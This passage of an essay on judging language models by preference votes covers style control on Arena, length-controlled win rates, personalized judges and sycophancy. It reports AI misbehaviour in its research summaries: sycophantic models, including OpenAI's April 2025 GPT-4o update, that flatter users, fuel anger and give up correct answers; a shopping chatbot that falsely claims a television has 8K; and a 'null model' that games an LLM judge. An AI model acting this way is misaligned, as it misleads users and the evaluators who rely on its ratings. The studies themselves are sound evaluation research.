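Length matters far more than the other features. An answer that is one unit longer on the common scale has 1.28 times the odds of winning, which raises its chance in an even match from 50% to 56%. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, presumably because long answers tend to have more lists. A coefficient therefore depends on which other features the evaluator includes.

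With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Formatting hurt Claude 3 Opus more than length did, since controlling for formatting alone would have put it 8th and controlling for length alone 14th. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and moved only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts. The top model, a version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o, stayed first.

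Scale AI uses the same kind of regression but controls for length, Markdown and loading time. In its September 2025 results, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th, and controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. Scale AI had taken o3's answers directly from OpenAI's API, where the model often left out Markdown. Their plain look was therefore partly a result of the test's set-up, and few people would want that to count against o3 in the verdict.

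The 2024 rankings are out of date, but Arena still uses style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This exception implies that style control is the default for chat. Arena's 2026 *FAQ* still gives style control as a reason for using a regression that can include extra features. Arena publishes rankings both with and without the correction for text, vision, search and documents, so readers who think style should count can use the uncorrected ones.

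Arena now also uses the regression to correct for effects other than style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each effect.

### The 58% win after a correction

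In the earlier example, model A had a win rate of 58% against model B, which is 0.323 in log-odds. Suppose A's answers are longer than B's by 0.6 units on Arena's scale on every prompt, and that the coefficient for length is 0.25 in a regression on many other models' votes. Both numbers are invented. Length then accounts for 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.173 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, and A's lead falls from 56 rating points to 30.

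The evaluator has to get the coefficient from other models here, because if A's answers are always longer than B's by the same proportion, the evaluator can't use the 400 prompts to separate the effect of length from the effect of A being better. In a real test, the difference in length would vary from prompt to prompt, so the evaluator could estimate the coefficient from the test itself. But 400 verdicts would give only a rough estimate, which would make the 54% less certain than the 58%.

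The correction can also increase the winner's lead. If A had won 58% of the time with answers 0.6 units shorter than B's, the same calculation would raise A's win rate to about 62%.

The 54% is a prediction about answers that A didn't write, not a count of users' votes. It also breaks Zhang and Ranganath's rule that a model's score must rise whenever people become more likely to prefer its answer, because A's corrected score is meant to stay the same if A gains votes by writing longer answers. Supporters of the correction want this result, but anyone who thinks that users' choices are the standard will see it as a defect, especially since some users like a thorough, well-laid-out answer for its own sake.

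### What the regression can't separate

A style correction removes only the effects of the features it includes. In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the original four features. A language model classified the tone of each answer on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, while the number of emoji made almost no difference. With the two features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Before this change, a cheerful tone had counted as part of a model's strength. A confident manner or an impressive-looking set of references would also count until someone added a term for it.

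The regression may also remove too much. LMSYS warned that some other cause may make an answer both longer and better. On a reasoning question, for example, working through the problem step by step takes more words and makes a correct answer more likely. The regression may then attribute part of the improvement to length and subtract it.

An experiment in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* suggests that this happens. LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo either to be chatty or to explain things thoroughly, and had two LLM judges compare its answers with an older GPT-4's:

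| Instruction | Tokens, GPT-4 Turbo test | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Tokens, Claude 3 Opus test | Win rate, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 328 | 23.2% | 328 | 28.0% |
| Chatty | 361 | 23.9% | 375 | 28.5% |
| Detailed | 421 | 29.9% | 421 | 40.8% |

In the Claude 3 Opus test, the chatty answers added about half as much length as the detailed ones but got hardly any of their gain. Length alone can't explain the result, so LMSYS thought the detailed answers might have been more helpful. A correction based on token counts doesn't distinguish chatter from useful detail.

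Loading time is an even harder case. In Scale AI's regression, voters favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may see a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may omit the real cause. Models with extended thinking are slower, and if the extra reasoning improves their answers, controlling for loading time penalizes them for it. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from joint 2nd to 7th.

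Arena's regression assumes that each feature has the same effect on every prompt and for every model. Users probably want more words in an essay than in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a single coefficient will correct too little on some prompts and too much on others. LMArena (2025) found the coefficients fairly stable between April and July 2025. This supports using them from one month to the next, but the effects can still differ greatly between kinds of prompt when their average is stable. The exception for search shows that the effect of style can change with the task. AlpacaEval's method estimates a separate length effect for each model, but it too assumes that this effect is the same on all 805 prompts.

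Corrected scores also depend on the judge. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare the same five models against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking was much more reliable than the percentages.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Researchers still report length-controlled win rates, often to show that a training method has improved a small model, but they no longer all use the original baseline. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2024 that used GPT-4o as the judge and two different baselines. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GPT-4o's ratings raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o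 from 31.7% to 45.3%. Training it on a larger Llama model's ratings produced 62% of that gain against GPT-4o, but only 45% of the corresponding gain against the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A length-controlled win rate therefore means little unless the evaluator names the judge and the baseline, and two such figures are comparable only if both are the same.

Even with length controlled for, a judge can be easy to fool in other ways. Tsai and colleagues cite an attack on AlpacaEval by a "null model", which gives the same specially written reply to every prompt. The model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

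When comparing only two models, an evaluator can test the effect of length directly. If A's answers are longer, the evaluator can ask B for answers of about the same length and rerun the comparison on the same prompts. The instruction will also change the content of B's answers, so the test doesn't isolate length. But it compares answers that both models actually wrote, and it shows whether adding one sentence to B's instructions is enough for B to match A.

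## The view that preferences must be judged person by person

On the third view, an evaluator should judge each answer by the wishes of the person who asked for it. Some people want long answers and others find them tiresome, but a length correction assumes that longer answers please or annoy everyone equally. If 58% of users always prefer model A and the rest always prefer model B, A's 58% win rate describes the mix of users rather than any one user's preference, and it would change if the mix changed.

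### A model that adapts to its users

The average does more harm when one of the models can adapt. Suppose 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones. Model A is always brief. Model C guesses what each user wants and is right 80% of the time. Their answers are equally good in other respects, so two brief answers tie. If each user judges the answers to their own prompts, C does as follows:

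| Users | C guesses right (80%) | C guesses wrong (20%) | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want brief answers (60%) | Tie | Loss | 40% |
| Want detailed answers (40%) | Win | Tie | 90% |

C's overall score is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90%, or 60%, so it beats A.

If a judge that has learned only the majority's preference replaces the users, it prefers the brief answer on every prompt. C gives brief answers to 80% of the first group and, by mistake, to 20% of the second, which makes 56% of all prompts. C ties on those prompts and loses on the rest, so it scores 28%, counting a tie as half a win. An evaluator who relied on this judge would reject a model that gives 80% of users what they want and keep one that does so for 60%.

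Making C better at guessing users' preferences would hardly raise its score with the majority-taste judge. If C guessed right every time, it would beat A with 70% of the users' votes, but the judge would still give it only 30%. To reach 50% with that judge, C would have to answer everyone briefly, as A does.

But adapting to each user doesn't always help. C beats A only if it guesses users' preferences correctly more often than the majority's share of users, which is 60% here. If 90% of users wanted brief answers, C's 80% accuracy would give it a win rate of only 45% against A.

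Live votes already reflect each user's wishes, so a plain win rate would show C's 60% lead. But a model on Arena sees only the current conversation, which gives C little basis for guessing what the user wants. The 28% result is a risk when a reward model or a hired rater decides for users. A standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked, so if 60% of its training votes favor brief answers, it will tend to favor them for everyone. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of some people putting helpfulness first and others harmlessness. A single shared model averages the two preferences and may suit neither group.

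### How much users differ

All this matters only if real users disagree in lasting ways. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue in *Personalized Benchmarking* that they do. From an early set of Arena votes, they took the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, ranked the models separately for each user, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.04, almost none, with the Bradley–Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo, a method from chess that adjusts both players' ratings slightly after each game.

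The data are too sparse to support Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that overall rankings fail most users. The users had an average of 59 prompts each, spread over 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's votes. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if all 115 people had the same taste. Elo and Bradley–Terry were applied to the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the methods. Elo starts every model at the same rating and adjusts that rating in small steps, while Bradley–Terry can give an extreme rating to a model that happened to win all its few votes. A better test would check whether half of a user's votes predict the other half more accurately than the overall ranking does.

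Groups of users provide more votes than individuals. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided 37,109 Arena votes from 2025 by the language of the prompt. English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has 1/150 of Opus's input price, but the majorities in Polish, Russian and Chinese preferred Gemini. The English-language majority also preferred Mistral Medium to Llama 4 Maverick, and the same three groups disagreed.

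Khalaf and colleagues measure reversals by the chance that two randomly drawn groups favor different models, with larger groups drawn more often. The rate for Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 46.7%, close to the 50% maximum under their method. But the measure ignores the size of each majority, and the pair received only 86 direct votes: 54 in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If Chinese-language voters preferred Opus 4 55% of the time, about 41% of five-vote samples would still favor Gemini. The pair also had one of the five highest reversal rates among 253 possible pairs, and chance alone would produce some reversals among that many. An evaluator would need more votes to justify choosing a different model for Chinese-language users.

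### A weighted set of models in place of a ranking

Khalaf and colleagues want to replace the leaderboard's ranking with a lottery, which is a set of models with a probability attached to each. They start from the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. Let M_ij be model i's margin over model j, meaning its share of their direct votes minus j's share. If p_i is the probability of drawing model i, the rule chooses the probabilities that maximize

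the smallest value, over all opponents j, of Σ p_i × M_ij

No opponent can then beat a model drawn from the lottery more than half the time on average.

In the earlier three-model cycle, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. The maximal lottery gives A and B 40% each and C 20%. Against A, for instance, the lottery gains 0.2 × 0.4 from C and loses 0.4 × 0.2 from B, so the two cancel out. If one model beats all the others, the lottery gives it 100%.

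On the pooled Arena votes, the maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all of the probability, although the model did poorly in some languages. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the result for the least favorable mix of groups. The evaluator sets how far this mix may differ from the recorded one. If no difference is allowed, the rule is the ordinary maximal lottery. When any mix was allowed, including one with only Polish-language voters, the robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

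They tested the lotteries on the 20% of votes they had held out. As the allowed range of mixes grew, the win rate in the worst-served language rose, and the win rate in the best-served one fell slightly. The gain is better evidence of real differences between groups than the individual reversals are, because it appeared in new votes. But some of it may come from spreading the risk of a poor estimate. The lottery's win rate was about 6 points lower on new votes than on the votes used to build it, and the robust version reduced that gap to about 2 points.

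Choosing between two models by lottery serves people with different tastes poorly. Suppose model B always gives detailed answers, and take the same 60/40 population. If the rule allows for any mix of users, the robust lottery gives A and B 50% each, so every user gets their preferred style half the time. Giving everyone A would satisfy 60% of users. Letting each user choose would satisfy them all, so the models are more useful as a set of options. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers a user who tries a leaderboard's top three models to find one they like, and argues that a large group with shared preferences should be fairly represented in the outcome. A ranking based on the majority's taste could fill all three places with models that give brief answers.

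### From a person's history to a judge

Serving users individually requires an estimate of what each one wants. Follow-up messages are the most plentiful evidence. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on them directly. After the user replies to an answer, the same model reads the prompt again with the reply attached. Each word of the original answer then gets a score:

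score = log[P(word, given the prompt and the follow-up) / P(word, given the prompt)]

Both probabilities also depend on the preceding words. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint makes the unwanted words less likely. A word whose probability falls from 50% to 10% scores −1.61, and training then makes the model less likely to write it. When the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, the scores stay near zero.

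The personalization experiments used simulated users. The researchers wrote short profiles, such as one for a user who prefers concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, and a language model wrote follow-ups as that user. On a summarization task, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and used the larger Qwen3-8B as both the simulated user and the judge. The judge received the same profile as the simulated user, so the same profile guided both training and judging. The judge compared pairs of answers to 256 held-out prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 follow-ups and more than 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model did when given the profile in its prompt.

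The experiment shows that a model can learn a simple preference from complaints. But the judge was told the preference, so the experiment did not test whether it could infer a real person's wishes from their messages. Even in simulation, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were too unreliable to play the user and the judge for a wider range of prompts and more complex profiles, so Kleine Buening and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5.

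*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did use real people. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each task had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgments each and could choose either answer or "neutral". For every annotator, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as possible examples and tested an LLM judge on the other 60. The judge read up to eight of the examples, then predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would choose.

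Some examples also included a log of how the annotator used the interface, such as what they opened and for how long. Others included the annotator's spoken explanation, recorded while they watched a replay of their own work. Averaged over all models and numbers of examples, accuracy on helpfulness was 50.1% with past judgments alone, 49.2% with the interface logs added, and 53.7% with the explanations added. Accuracy on harmlessness was 48.9%, 45.7% and 50.5%, respectively. The logs are easy to collect but made the judge less accurate, perhaps because a long pause can mean either interest or confusion. Collecting an explanation took about five times as long per item.

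Personalized reward models can work with fewer examples if they have learned from many other users. Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) describe one in *P-GenRM*. The model reads three of a user's past choices, writes a short description of that person's preferences, draws up weighted criteria for the current question, and scores both answers against them. The criteria can change with the subject. For one user, the model gave the most weight to specific, usable suggestions when the question was about music, and added openness to several viewpoints as a criterion when it was about moral responsibility.

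The tests of P-GenRM covered 131 Arena users and 720 users from PRISM, a data set of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated several answers at each turn. The table compares both kinds of judge with versions that had no information about the individual. PersonaJudge's figures are for its recommended setting, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken explanations. P-GenRM's figures are for the 8-billion-parameter version.

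| Judge | Test | People | Accuracy without personal data | Accuracy with personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaJudge | Harmlessness | 21 | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| PersonaJudge | Helpfulness | 21 | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| P-GenRM | Arena | 131 | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM | PRISM | 720 | 63.3% | 65.3% |

Random guessing would score 33% in the PersonaJudge tests, which had three options, and 50% in the P-GenRM tests, which had two.

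P-GenRM's advantage on Arena was smaller with larger models. At 70 billion parameters, it scored 73.4% and the ordinary reward model scored 71.1%, a gap about the size of the uncertainty. Averaging 16 scorings based on the user's own history with 8 based on similar users raised the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy to 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Scorings based on similar users alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%, lower than the ordinary reward model.

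PersonaJudge's gains look smaller when compared with a simple rule that always predicts each annotator's most frequent label. This rule can work because some annotators choose "neutral" much more often than others. PersonaJudge was 1.9 points less accurate than the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge predicted the annotator's label 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority label would always be wrong in these cases, but a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

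### Testing the judge on later choices

A personal judge has to predict choices it hasn't seen, and the simplest way to test this is to divide each user's history by date. Suppose a user has made 100 choices. The evaluator can infer the user's preferences from the first 60, use the next 20 to settle details such as how many examples the judge reads, and measure accuracy on the last 20. Any written profile must also come from the first 60, because a profile based on the whole history would contain information about the test choices.

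A random split gives an easier test than real use, because the judge can learn from choices made after the one it has to predict. In some data, later turns even reveal the answer. On Scale AI's Showdown, for example, the conversation continues from the answer the user picked. P-GenRM avoids this by using only choices made before the turn it judges. Splitting by date also shows whether a user's profile has become outdated. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulations, the user switched to the opposite preference after 250 messages, and a judge based on the earlier messages would have been wrong from then on.

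All the comparisons from one turn should stay on the same side of the training-test split. If a PRISM user rates four answers to a prompt, the evaluator gets six pairs. If the training data show that the user preferred the first answer to the second and the second to the third, the judge can predict the choice between the first and the third without knowing anything about the user's general taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns whole turns to training or testing. It also runs a separate test on users absent from training, which shows how well the judge would work for a new user.

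The accuracy figure should be compared with that of a shared judge, which shows how much can be predicted without personal data, and with the accuracy of always guessing the user's most frequent label, which shows how much comes from habit. Another useful check is to give the judge a different person's history. When He and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness, so the right person's examples helped, but only by a few points.

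### Sparse data, invented users and correctness

Most users leave too little evidence for a personal judge. When P-GenRM had one past choice per user, its accuracy on Arena was 59.8%, compared with 67.2% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy rose to 64.6% with two choices, and it needed three to beat the ordinary model. A fourth made no difference. Some tests provide even less evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has only one query per user, so it adapts methods that rely on several.

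More data may not solve the problem. Eldagla and colleagues trained reward models that split each user's preferences into a shared part and a personal part:

reward for user u = e · V(w + δ_u)

Here e is the list of numbers that represents a prompt and an answer, V is a small set of scoring directions, w holds the weights that all users share, and δ_u is user u's departure from those weights. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward model. When the researchers did this for 200 users in the Community Alignment data set, who had a median of 225 pairs each, accuracy on held-out pairs changed by less than 0.1 points. Including δ_u didn't help even for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs, and it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for new users with five pairs each. On PRISM, a user's own scoring direction predicted their choices no better than another user's did.

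The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On 60 invented users with conflicting tastes, personal scoring was right 91% of the time and shared scoring 52%. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that their model can't represent. P-GenRM's two-point gain on PRISM doesn't contradict their result, because it was tested on data selected to be highly personalizable. The two studies suggest that a shared judge is the right default. An evaluator can switch to a personal judge for users whose later choices the personal judge predicts better, and can use groups such as language communities where individual histories are too short.

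Invented users avoid the shortage of data but may be too easy to predict. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalized reward models on three widely used benchmarks, none of which relies on real people's tastes. Two have invented users who care about different aspects of quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. These users follow their rules consistently, whereas a real person may want a short answer one day and a long one the next.

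A study with real users gave much worse results. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) examined systems that write research reports tailored to the reader. Four LLM judges were given six examples and the same background material as the users, including papers the users had chosen. The judges were no better at predicting whether users would like the systems' output than a rule that always gave the most common answer. Invented users are still useful for checking whether a method can recover a known preference, but a claim that model C suits its actual users better than model A must be based on those users' own choices.

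A personal judge may also reward a wrong answer because it is written in the style the user prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues told their judge to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and not to judge factual correctness. That makes sense in an experiment on whether a model can learn a style, but it would be a bad way to choose a model for real use, since someone who likes short answers still wants them to be true.

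The evaluator can measure correctness separately. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote benchmark prompts to suit different kinds of user and had models answer them. One model's win rate against another was 77% for an invented beginner and 43% for an invented researcher. The paper then used the original benchmark's tests to check whether the models still solved the problems when the prompts were rewritten. In the earlier example, suppose that on 10% of all prompts, C's attempts to adapt make its answer wrong while A's is right, and that C would otherwise score 60% on these prompts, as it does overall. Counting them all as losses for C lowers its overall score from 60% to 54%.

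## The view that approval is not the same as benefit

A personal judge could predict every choice a user makes and still pick the model that serves that user worse. People vote right after reading two answers, before they have acted on either. They can judge a wedding toast that early, but someone who asks which television to buy, or whether to apologize to a sister, finds out only later whether the advice was good, and sometimes never does. An answer that takes the user's side can win the vote whether or not it is right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. On the fourth view, a preference test tends to reward sycophancy, so evaluators must also measure what the answers do for users.

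### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

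The offline tests, which cover skills such as math and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' unease.

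Besides flattering people, the released model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI saw as a possible risk to mental health. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second account, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a release over behavioral faults even when the A/B results were good.

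The episode shows that a model can do well in a preference test and still be unfit for release. It is weaker evidence of what caused the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures. User feedback also helped expose the fault, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. The approval that misled the company came from a small, early trial.

### Experiments with flattering models

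*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The paper's first version (2025) gives the instructions for these chats, in which the model treated one group's actions as justified and the other group's as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

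In the live chats, people whose model took their side rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, they rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right. A warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute, so correcting votes for style wouldn't solve the problem.

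Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the gap may come from people reacting to being told off. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologize. Stated intentions may also differ from behavior. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither kind of advice changed what people did when they had real incentives.

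Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 500 people had three short chats about a personal problem, one each with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. When asked which version they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Because these people preferred it to both alternatives, it would have won at least 54.6% of direct votes against the neutral version. Participants who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

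Another 1,364 people were each assigned one of the three versions or no AI for a three-week trial. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, but was less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single chat with the sycophantic model did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict any more than a chat with the neutral model did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from their disapproving model. In Ibrahim's experiments, people clearly preferred the sycophantic model, but the harm was small.

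Approval ratings can also miss a large difference between two models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Without such pressure, all four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test.

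Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the default. Ratings of the default and the most sycophantic version did not differ significantly. An evaluator who had only these ratings and the general-knowledge scores would have judged those two versions about equal, although the most sycophantic one gave up correct answers far more readily.

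Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people revise emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final drafts were about equally good in all four groups. The accuracy-first version was therefore no worse as a writing aid, but its accuracy brought no measurable gain. Its instructions changed its manner as well as how often it agreed, so people may have rated it lower because it seemed less respectful, which is a real fault.

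### Ratings before and after the outcome

Shopping advice allows a cleaner test, because a product either has the feature the customer needs or doesn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating given right after a chat is partly a forecast, and that the chatbot's own words can influence it:

immediate rating: based on the average benefit over the outcomes the user expects

hindsight rating: based on the benefit of the outcome that occurs

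In their shopping task, the benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the benefit is 0. A second chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K. If the customer is 90% sure the claim is true and expects a benefit of 0.8 if it is, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.62. The actual benefit of buying it is −1, because the television lacks 8K. A vote taken before the television arrives would favor the second chatbot.

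Liang and colleagues used preference training to make two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. A larger Llama model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. For one version, it chose right after deciding whether to buy. For the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether their product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate was the share who returned it.

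| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots received about the same immediate ratings, but their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much users benefited. Participants shopped for products that met assigned requirements and learned the result within minutes, whereas real buyers may not discover a problem with a purchase for months.

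Users never notice some harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted, or judged something, against their own values. Users in those conversations often expressed regret, for example after sending messages the AI had drafted and later feeling that "it wasn't me". But the share was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. These are correlations, since users chose what to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, they suggest that delayed ratings work best for harms that people discover.

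### What to measure beside the win rate

To collect delayed ratings, the evaluator has to give up the side-by-side format, because a user who has read both models' advice can't follow each separately. Instead, each person gets one model and rates it days or weeks later. The evaluator would need about 400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction. Another option is to show a judge a simulated outcome before it votes, as Liang and colleagues did in training. This is much quicker but relies on a realistic simulation.

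An evaluator can measure task outcomes without relying on the user's opinion, by checking whether the code runs or the product meets the requirement. Naveed and Fain had an LLM score every email draft in their study without telling it which version had given the feedback. Measuring outcomes works when everyone agrees on the goal. Expert review can cover some of the other cases, since a doctor may spot a dangerous dose in an answer that a patient found reassuring. But experts have their own tastes, and OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression to weigh against favorable data.

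A sycophancy test is cheaper and needs no users. The evaluator gives a model the same request with and without a hint of what the user hopes to hear. When Naveed and Fain added a statement that the user really liked a piece of work, the default GPT-5.4-mini gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of non-tied comparisons, and the accuracy-first version did so in 65.2%.

Another test presents the same conflict once from each side, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide who was right. In 24.6% of 1,591 conflicts, the default version told both people that they weren't in the wrong. The most sycophantic version did so in 62.7%. The ideal rate isn't zero, because some conflicts are nobody's fault, but a large gap between two models is a warning of sycophancy.

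An ordinary reward model may not detect the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts meant to provoke answers that undermine users' own judgment, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the highest-scoring of Claude's answers. This did not change the rate of harmful answers much.

Developers have begun to publish measurements from real use. Two of the four people behind *Who's in Charge?* worked at Anthropic, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite another Anthropic analysis, from 2026, that found sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. But *Who's in Charge?* looked at single conversations, so it couldn't track what happened to users afterward.

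An evaluator with two figures also needs a rule for using them. Suppose model A wins 58% of votes against model B but sticks to the right answer under pressure only 60% of the time, compared with 82% for B. Combining these figures into a single score would require knowing how many votes a correct answer is worth, which nobody knows. OpenAI's rule that bad behavior can block a release avoids this problem, although someone still has to decide how much sycophancy is too much.

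### Who decides what is good for the user

A television without 8K is clearly the wrong choice for someone who needs 8K, but whether someone should apologize to a sister depends on their values. Sharma and colleagues themselves hold that people must discover their own values, and warn that a well-meaning AI can disempower users by substituting its judgment for theirs. An evaluator who overrules users' votes can make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a robust wish to defer to someone else.

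Validation can also benefit users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT as an accessible source of support, including one whose mental health improved. Others lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery.

A considered later judgment is still a preference. Someone who takes users' choices as the standard can accept the shopping results and ask for the vote later, and Zhang and Ranganath's theorem also applies to later votes. But later votes have faults too. Good advice can turn out badly by chance, and an answer can change the standard by which the user later judges it. For example, a user whom a chatbot convinced that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may still be grateful a month later.

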